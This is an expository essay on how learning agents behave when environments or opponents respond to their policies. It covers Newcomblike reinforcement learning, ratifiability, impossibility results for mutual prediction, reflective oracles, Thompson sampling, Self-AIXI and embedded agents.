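With three players, two can reach an agreement that leaves everyone worse off than necessary. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if their requests are 3, 3 and 1, or 1, 1 and 3. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. If all three start by asking for 3 and lower their demands together, Alice and Bob will settle at 2, although all three would have done better by asking for 3, 3 and 1.

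The argument that agents will reach such equilibria is still informal. It covers one type of learning rule, and it assumes that an agent can always recover from testing a false hypothesis, which is false against an opponent that defects forever after a single defection. The simplified model also has no probabilities in its hypotheses, so although it can represent an opponent that cooperates 99 times and then defects once, it can't represent one that defects at random 1% of the time. The only hypothesis that remains compatible with such an opponent is the one that allows every response.

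## Learning when one's random policy is itself predicted

An agent that learns by trial and error usually makes some of its choices at random, and the people and programs around it may come to know the odds. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers can't tell which it has picked. Careful driving will probably do better, because it prevents accidents and makes trips only a little longer. But if a company then sells many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars. Trips become much slower, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trials measured how careful driving turns out when the car picks its style at random, not how it turns out when the car always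 drives carefully.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards. In its standard model, the Markov decision process, the agent's current state and act determine the probability of each reward and next state. In a Newcomblike decision process, these probabilities may also depend on the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each act in each state. The process has a set of states, a set of acts, a transition function T(s, a, π), a reward function R(s, a, s′, π), and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Here s is the current state, a is the act, s′ is the next state and π is the policy.

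The environment may respond to the policy in any way. This makes the model broader than a game, where the other players respond in their own interest.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability p. One-boxing pays 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10p. Two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and 5 otherwise, for an average of 10p + 5. The agent's average reward over both choices is 5 + 5p, which is highest if it always takes one box.

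The learners in the paper estimate the value of each act from the rewards that follow it. A softmax learner uses a temperature to turn these estimates into probabilities. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the act with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise explores. Both the temperature and ε fall towards zero over time. In Newcomb's problem, both kinds of learner find that two-boxing pays 5 more on average, whatever p is. They therefore take two boxes more often, which lowers p, which reduces the value of both acts. If their policies converge, they earn 5 instead of 10.

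A learner that assigned values to policies instead of acts would avoid this. If it tried p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for long periods, it would observe averages of 5.5, 7.5 and 9.5. Bell and colleagues note that most earlier work on learning in such problems used this method, and that those learners usually find the best of the policies they consider.

### Where a learner can settle

Suppose a learner's policy converges, its estimates become accurate, and in the limit it takes only the acts with the highest estimates. Bell and colleagues prove that the limiting policy must then be ratifiable, meaning that every act it might take has the highest expected reward given that policy. If one of these acts were worse than another, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this and it would take that act less often, so its policy would not have converged.

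The learner must explore forever if its estimates are to become accurate even for acts the limiting policy doesn't use. If it stops exploring, the theorem guarantees only that the acts it still takes are equally good. Any deterministic policy satisfies this weaker condition, so a learner that begins by one-boxing and rarely tries anything else may continue to one-box.

The theorem limits which policies a learner can settle on in games. If the opponent always uses the same policy as the learner, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against such an opponent, the learner can therefore settle only on defection. In a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the policy and plays a best reply to it, the learner can settle only on a policy that secures the best guaranteed result. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing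 each move a third of the time, and some learners do learn to do so.

A learner that settles on a ratifiable policy can do much worse than it would with the best policy. In another of the paper's examples, the learner takes the first of two acts with probability p. The second act yields a reward of −100(p − 1/2)², and the first always yields 1 more. The best policy is p = 0.505, which gives an average reward of about 0.5. But because the first act yields more at every p, the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which gives a reward of −24.

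A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it.

### Learners that never settle

In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An epsilon-greedy learner never does this, because it always favours one city. Death foresees which one, the learner's estimate for that city falls, and the learner comes to favour the other. A learner that explores forever therefore can't converge to any policy.

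Death responds to the learner's current policy, not its long-run average, so the learner isn't protected even if it spends half its time in each city. With ε = 0.01, it survives about 2% of the time, while a learner that tossed a fair coin every day would survive half the time.

Bell and colleagues prove that the long-run frequencies of nearly deterministic learners in single-state problems must meet two conditions. First, any two acts with a positive long-run frequency must yield the same reward when the learner takes each of them all the time. Second, if several acts have a positive long-run frequency, then whenever one of them is the usual act, some other act must look at least as good. Death in Damascus meets both conditions, since staying and leaving are equally fatal for a predictable agent.

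Softmax learners can do better because they can mix. The paper tests them on an asymmetric version of the problem, in which the reward is 10 for escaping Death, 0 for meeting him in Damascus, and 5 for meeting him in Aleppo. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability p, the expected reward is 10p in Damascus and 10 − 5p in Aleppo. These are equal at p = 2/3, which is also the best policy, with an average reward of 6.67. An epsilon-greedy learner can't keep mixing the two cities in this version, because always going to Aleppo gives 5 and always staying in Damascus gives 0. If its frequencies settle and it spreads its exploration evenly over time, it must go to Aleppo nearly always and average about 5.

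Bell and colleagues set the temperature in round n to n^(−α), so a larger α means faster cooling. They ran 20,000 simulations for each value of α they tested, and 510,000 for each value between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. Learners that cooled slowly enough reliably reached the two-to-one mixture. Faster cooling made success less likely, and the plot of success rate against α had a distinct kink at α = 0.5. The kink may occur there because the random error in an average of n rewards shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5). If the temperature falls faster than this, small chance errors in the estimates can make the learner's choices nearly deterministic.

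Slow cooling doesn't always help. The paper's Repellor Problem has three acts, and the reward for each is higher if the learner often takes the next act in a fixed cycle. When all three probabilities are above 1/4, each act also gets a bonus, which is larger for acts the learner takes more often. The only ratifiable policy is to take each act a third of the time. But near this policy, an act the learner slightly favours gets a larger bonus, so the learner favours it even more. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner almost surely never settles if it keeps exploring and updates its estimates for all three acts at the same rate.

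They suspect, but haven't proved, that the same thing happens in a more natural game. The learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same move probabilities, and a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five runs of a softmax learner with the temperature falling as 1/log t, the policy showed no sign of converging. In five runs of an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.01, the learner switched between moves at longer and longer intervals.

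Failing to converge may be fortunate here. If the learner uses probabilities r, p and s for the three moves, its average reward is

−(9/2)(1 − r² − p² − s²).

The only ratifiable policy is to choose each move a third of the time, which averages −3, the lowest of any policy. A learner that always played rock would draw every round and average 0, but it would keep finding that paper scores higher.

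### Players who cannot learn to predict each other

In Bell and colleagues' model, the environment responds to the agent's policy by a fixed rule. When two learners face each other, each changes its behaviour as it learns about the other, and accurate prediction may be impossible.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes a daily game of Matching Pennies in which the loser buys the winner an ice cream, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides the two players showed. Each player knows their own tastes but not the other's. Suppose the matcher predicts that the mismatcher will show tails, and therefore shows tails. If the mismatcher is also a good predictor, they foresee this and show heads, so the matcher's prediction was wrong. The players can both be right about each other's odds only if at least one of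 them randomises.

A player that maximises its expected payoff will randomise only if its options are exactly tied. If the mismatcher thinks the matcher will show heads with probability 0.127, for example, its options are tied only if its payoffs for the four outcomes satisfy one exact equation. But its payoffs come from a continuous range, and after any number of days there are only finitely many possible histories, and so finitely many predictions it could have made. The probability that any of them produces an exact tie is zero. The players therefore almost never randomise, and every day at least one of them makes a bad prediction.

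The economist James Jordan used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, whatever their beliefs and learning rules. They say a player learns to predict if the average squared difference between its forecasts and the other player's actual probabilities goes to zero. In the games they consider, with probability one, some player never learns to predict and play doesn't approach a Nash equilibrium. According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, the predicted and actual probabilities differ substantially a positive fraction of the time.

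The players' average behaviour may still look like an equilibrium. In fictitious play, each player makes the best reply to the frequencies of the other's past actions. In games like Matching Pennies, these frequencies approach the equilibrium odds, although the players may never randomise. An outside observer could then describe the long-run averages correctly while the players kept mispredicting each other.

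The impossibility depends on exact maximisation. If one option is better by 0.01, an exact maximiser takes it every time, but a softmax player at a temperature of 0.1 takes it only 52.5% of the time. Softmax players can therefore stay close to the equilibrium odds without an exact tie.

### A grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1993. They considered Bayesian players, who start with probabilities for each other's possible strategies and update them as they observe play. If each player gives a positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict each other and eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth.

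The condition is hard to satisfy. Foster and Young consider two players of Matching Pennies who each believe that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Each player updates its estimate of that probability and makes the best reply, which is almost always to show one side for certain. That side is sometimes heads and sometimes tails, so neither player uses the fixed odds that the other is trying to learn.

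Adding the missing strategy to the players' beliefs does not solve the problem. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, adding a strategy to one player's beliefs may change that player's best reply. The other player must then add this new reply to its beliefs, which may change its best reply too, and so on. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

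Wyeth and colleagues describe a small set of this kind for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which they take from Kalai and Lehrer. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a chosen round or until anybody defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 20 may want to start in round 19, which is another strategy in the set. But the set leaves out almost everything else players might do.

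John Nachbar proved that, in games like Matching Pennies, no set of strategies can have four attractive properties together:

- Players learn to predict any strategy in the set.
- The set is closed under simple changes, such as renaming the acts.
- For every random strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that always picks acts to which the random strategy gives more than some minimum probability.
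- Every player has a nearly best reply in the set.

Reflective oracles, which answer at random only when a probability equals the threshold in the query, allow a much larger set of strategies. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used them in 2016 to give the first solution for such a rich set. Their proof covered players who don't know the game and use Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, report that this earlier work neither stated nor proved a fully correct solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supply one.

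The set contains every strategy that a randomising program can carry out with the help of one particular reflective oracle. These programs can be listed, so a player can give each one a positive probability. The resulting mixture is also a strategy in the set, or can be made into one with the oracle's help. The best reply to the mixture is in the set too, because a program can find it by asking the oracle which act is better.

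Each player therefore gives positive probability to the other's actual policy, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. The randomness again comes from the oracle's answers when a player's options tie.

This solution lacks the third of Nachbar's properties. In round t, a strategy can query the oracle about the t-th program in the list and then do the opposite of what that program is more likely to do. If the program is deterministic, the strategy is certain to contradict it in that round. Every deterministic strategy in the set must therefore, in some round, pick an act that this strategy would never take.

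Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either. It requires payoffs drawn from a continuous range, whereas Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a program can compute. They also explain how exact ties can arise. Some programs in the list never produce an output, and the oracle assigns odds to their missing outputs. The players' beliefs average over all the programs, so the oracle can influence those beliefs enough to make two acts exactly equal in value.

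The players must still share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate people, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of the same culture or parts of one mind.

### Thompson sampling in unknown games

A Bayesian player may fail to learn the game it is playing. If the player thinks an unfamiliar act could cause permanent harm, it may never try the act, and so never find out that the act is safe and valuable.

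A player that uses Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Then it updates its probabilities and draws again. If it gives 70% probability to a hypothesis under which act A is best and 30% to one under which act B is best, it has a 30% chance of drawing the second hypothesis and choosing B, even if A has the higher expected payoff.

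The player must follow each hypothesis long enough to see whether a long-term plan succeeds. In Wyeth and colleagues' version, this period covers all but a small fraction of the total weight the player gives to future rewards, and that fraction shrinks to zero over time. If each round's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, the first seven rounds cover just over half of the total weight and the first 44 cover 99%.

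This procedure makes one draw and then follows a fixed plan, like a mixed strategy. The paper shows that the player can get the same overall odds by drawing a fresh act in each round, with probabilities that depend on the history. A program with access to the oracle can carry out this version, so it belongs to the set of strategies that the players already consider. The players' initial probabilities must add up to 1, because otherwise a draw might produce no hypothesis.

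Wyeth and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each one's strategy is a nearly best reply goes to 1. The players don't need to know the rules of the game, or even that other players exist. Each treats the others as part of its surroundings. As with the oracle, a computer can only approximate these strategies.

The guarantee compares a player's future with the best future still available to it. A player can therefore satisfy the guarantee even after permanently harming itself while testing a hypothesis. Two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma who have provoked each other into defecting forever can also satisfy it, since defection is then each player's best reply.

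### Agents that predict their own acts

So far, each player has predicted everyone except itself. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans its entire future. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own future actions from its past behaviour. At each step, it takes the action that looks best, assuming it will behave as predicted afterwards. Since its past actions improved on its predictions, it can learn to expect further improvements.

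Self-AIXI also needs a grain of truth, meaning that its own policy must be among those it considers. Catt and colleagues didn't construct a set of policies that meets this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues do so with reflective oracles. They do not prove that the agent eventually plans as well as AIXI, because that result needs a further condition on how the agent would behave in situations it does not reach. They find it more plausible here that all the predictions could use one oracle, because a single agent makes them.

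Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its surroundings, so it learns nothing about other agents from observing its own acts. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues instead consider hypotheses about whole universes, each describing how the agent and everything else behave. An agent updates its probabilities for these universes after each of its own acts and each observation. It chooses by conditioning on its acts, as an EDT agent does.

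A simplified example shows how this affects the Prisoner's Dilemma. With probability s, the other player is a copy, and both cooperate or both defect with equal probability. Otherwise, the players' choices are independent, and each is equally likely to cooperate or defect. With Osborne's payoffs, which Meulemans and colleagues also use, cooperating is worth 1 + s and defecting is worth 2 − s:

| Probability that the other player is a copy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
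|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

The agent cooperates if s is above 1/2. A CDT agent would not update on its own act. It would always think the other player equally likely to cooperate or defect, so it would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2.

### How much uncertainty an embedded agent needs

Conditioning on an act makes sense only if the act has positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's predictions give positive probability to every possible history and every act that might follow it. The agent can meet this requirement by giving positive probability to one universe in which everything happens at random. It need not act randomly, because the requirement concerns only its beliefs. The copying programs, by contrast, must cooperate outright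 with probability ε. Similarly, each of Adrian Hutter's transparent learners (2020) must answer independently of the other with probability at least ε.

Meeting this requirement does not make the agent's estimates accurate. Suppose the agent in the example is 99% sure that the other player is a copy, but also believes that copies always defect. If it considers cooperating, only the universes in which the players choose independently remain. Cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting about 1.005, so the agent defects, as it expected to.

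In this case, a little more uncertainty changes the result. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1 in 30,000 to a copy cooperating. Its own cooperation would still be strong evidence that the other player is not a copy, but would leave a probability of about 0.7% that the other player is a cooperating copy. Cooperating is then worth about 1.007, slightly more than defecting. The result depends on which hypotheses still allow the act, and a random universe added only to avoid division by zero may provide no useful information about copies.

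### Embedded equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing its strategy while the others' strategies stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues define two equilibria for agents whose choices may be evidence about one another. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with the others'. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents instead share a way of evaluating changes of policy that reflects how similar they really are. Two copies of an agent can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma in an embedded equilibrium, although mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

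In a repeated game, embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth eventually play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. They approach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. If the agents can't observe everything or don't know the rewards, Meulemans and colleagues prove only that they converge to a weaker, correlated form of the subjective equilibrium.

The two kinds of equilibrium can differ because learning corrects an agent's predictions about what actually happens, but not necessarily its beliefs about acts it never takes. Suppose two strangers each believe that the other is probably a copy, and both cooperate in every round. A copy and a stranger who always cooperates would produce the same observations, so neither agent discovers its mistake. Defecting once would reveal the difference if the other player was a stranger. But if an agent used a private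 coin to decide when to defect, a copy would usually still cooperate and so look like a stranger.

False beliefs about similarity can also lower an agent's payoff. If one agent is confident that it has met a copy and the other is not, the first cooperates and the second exploits it. The first agent will soon see that their choices differ, but it gets nothing until then.

### Similarity as information

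Meulemans and colleagues measure how closely an agent connects its own policy with its surroundings. Let w(π) be its initial probability for the policy π, w(ν) its probability for the environment ν, and w(π, ν) its probability for the universe that combines them. The degree of similarity in that universe is

log( w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ).

If the policy and the environment are independent, this is zero. If they are independent in every universe, and every universe gives each act and observation a positive probability, an embedded agent behaves just like an agent that keeps its beliefs about itself separate.

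Suppose instead that there are two equally likely policies, and the other player is certain to have the same one as the agent. Each of the two possible universes has probability 1/2, while w(π) × w(ν) is 1/4. The degree of similarity is log 2, or one bit. An agent's total prediction error, measured in bits, is at most the negative logarithm of the probability it initially gave the true universe. Recognising the similarity therefore lowers this limit from two bits to one. An agent can predict a similar player even in a new situation by considering what it would do itself.

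This is an upper limit, so the agent's actual error may not fall by as much. Believing that the players are similar also makes prediction harder in universes where they differ.

The agents need not start with an explicit belief in copies. A program that describes two similar players can use the same code for both, so it is shorter than one that describes two unrelated players. Agents that give shorter programs more probability therefore also give more probability to similar players. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such beliefs always connect an agent's policy with its environment to some extent, but the connection may be too weak for cooperation. In the example above, cooperation required the agent to think it more likely than not that the other player was a copy.

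For these predictions to be consistent, the agent needs a set of universes that includes some containing agents like itself. Ordinary programs are not enough, because an agent that plans perfectly using predictions about all of them is not itself an ordinary program. Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle solution to embedded agents. They also develop an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which makes consistent predictions about universes where agents use that same predictor. They prove that one exists, so embedded agents can have a grain of truth about themselves and one another while still considering every computable universe.
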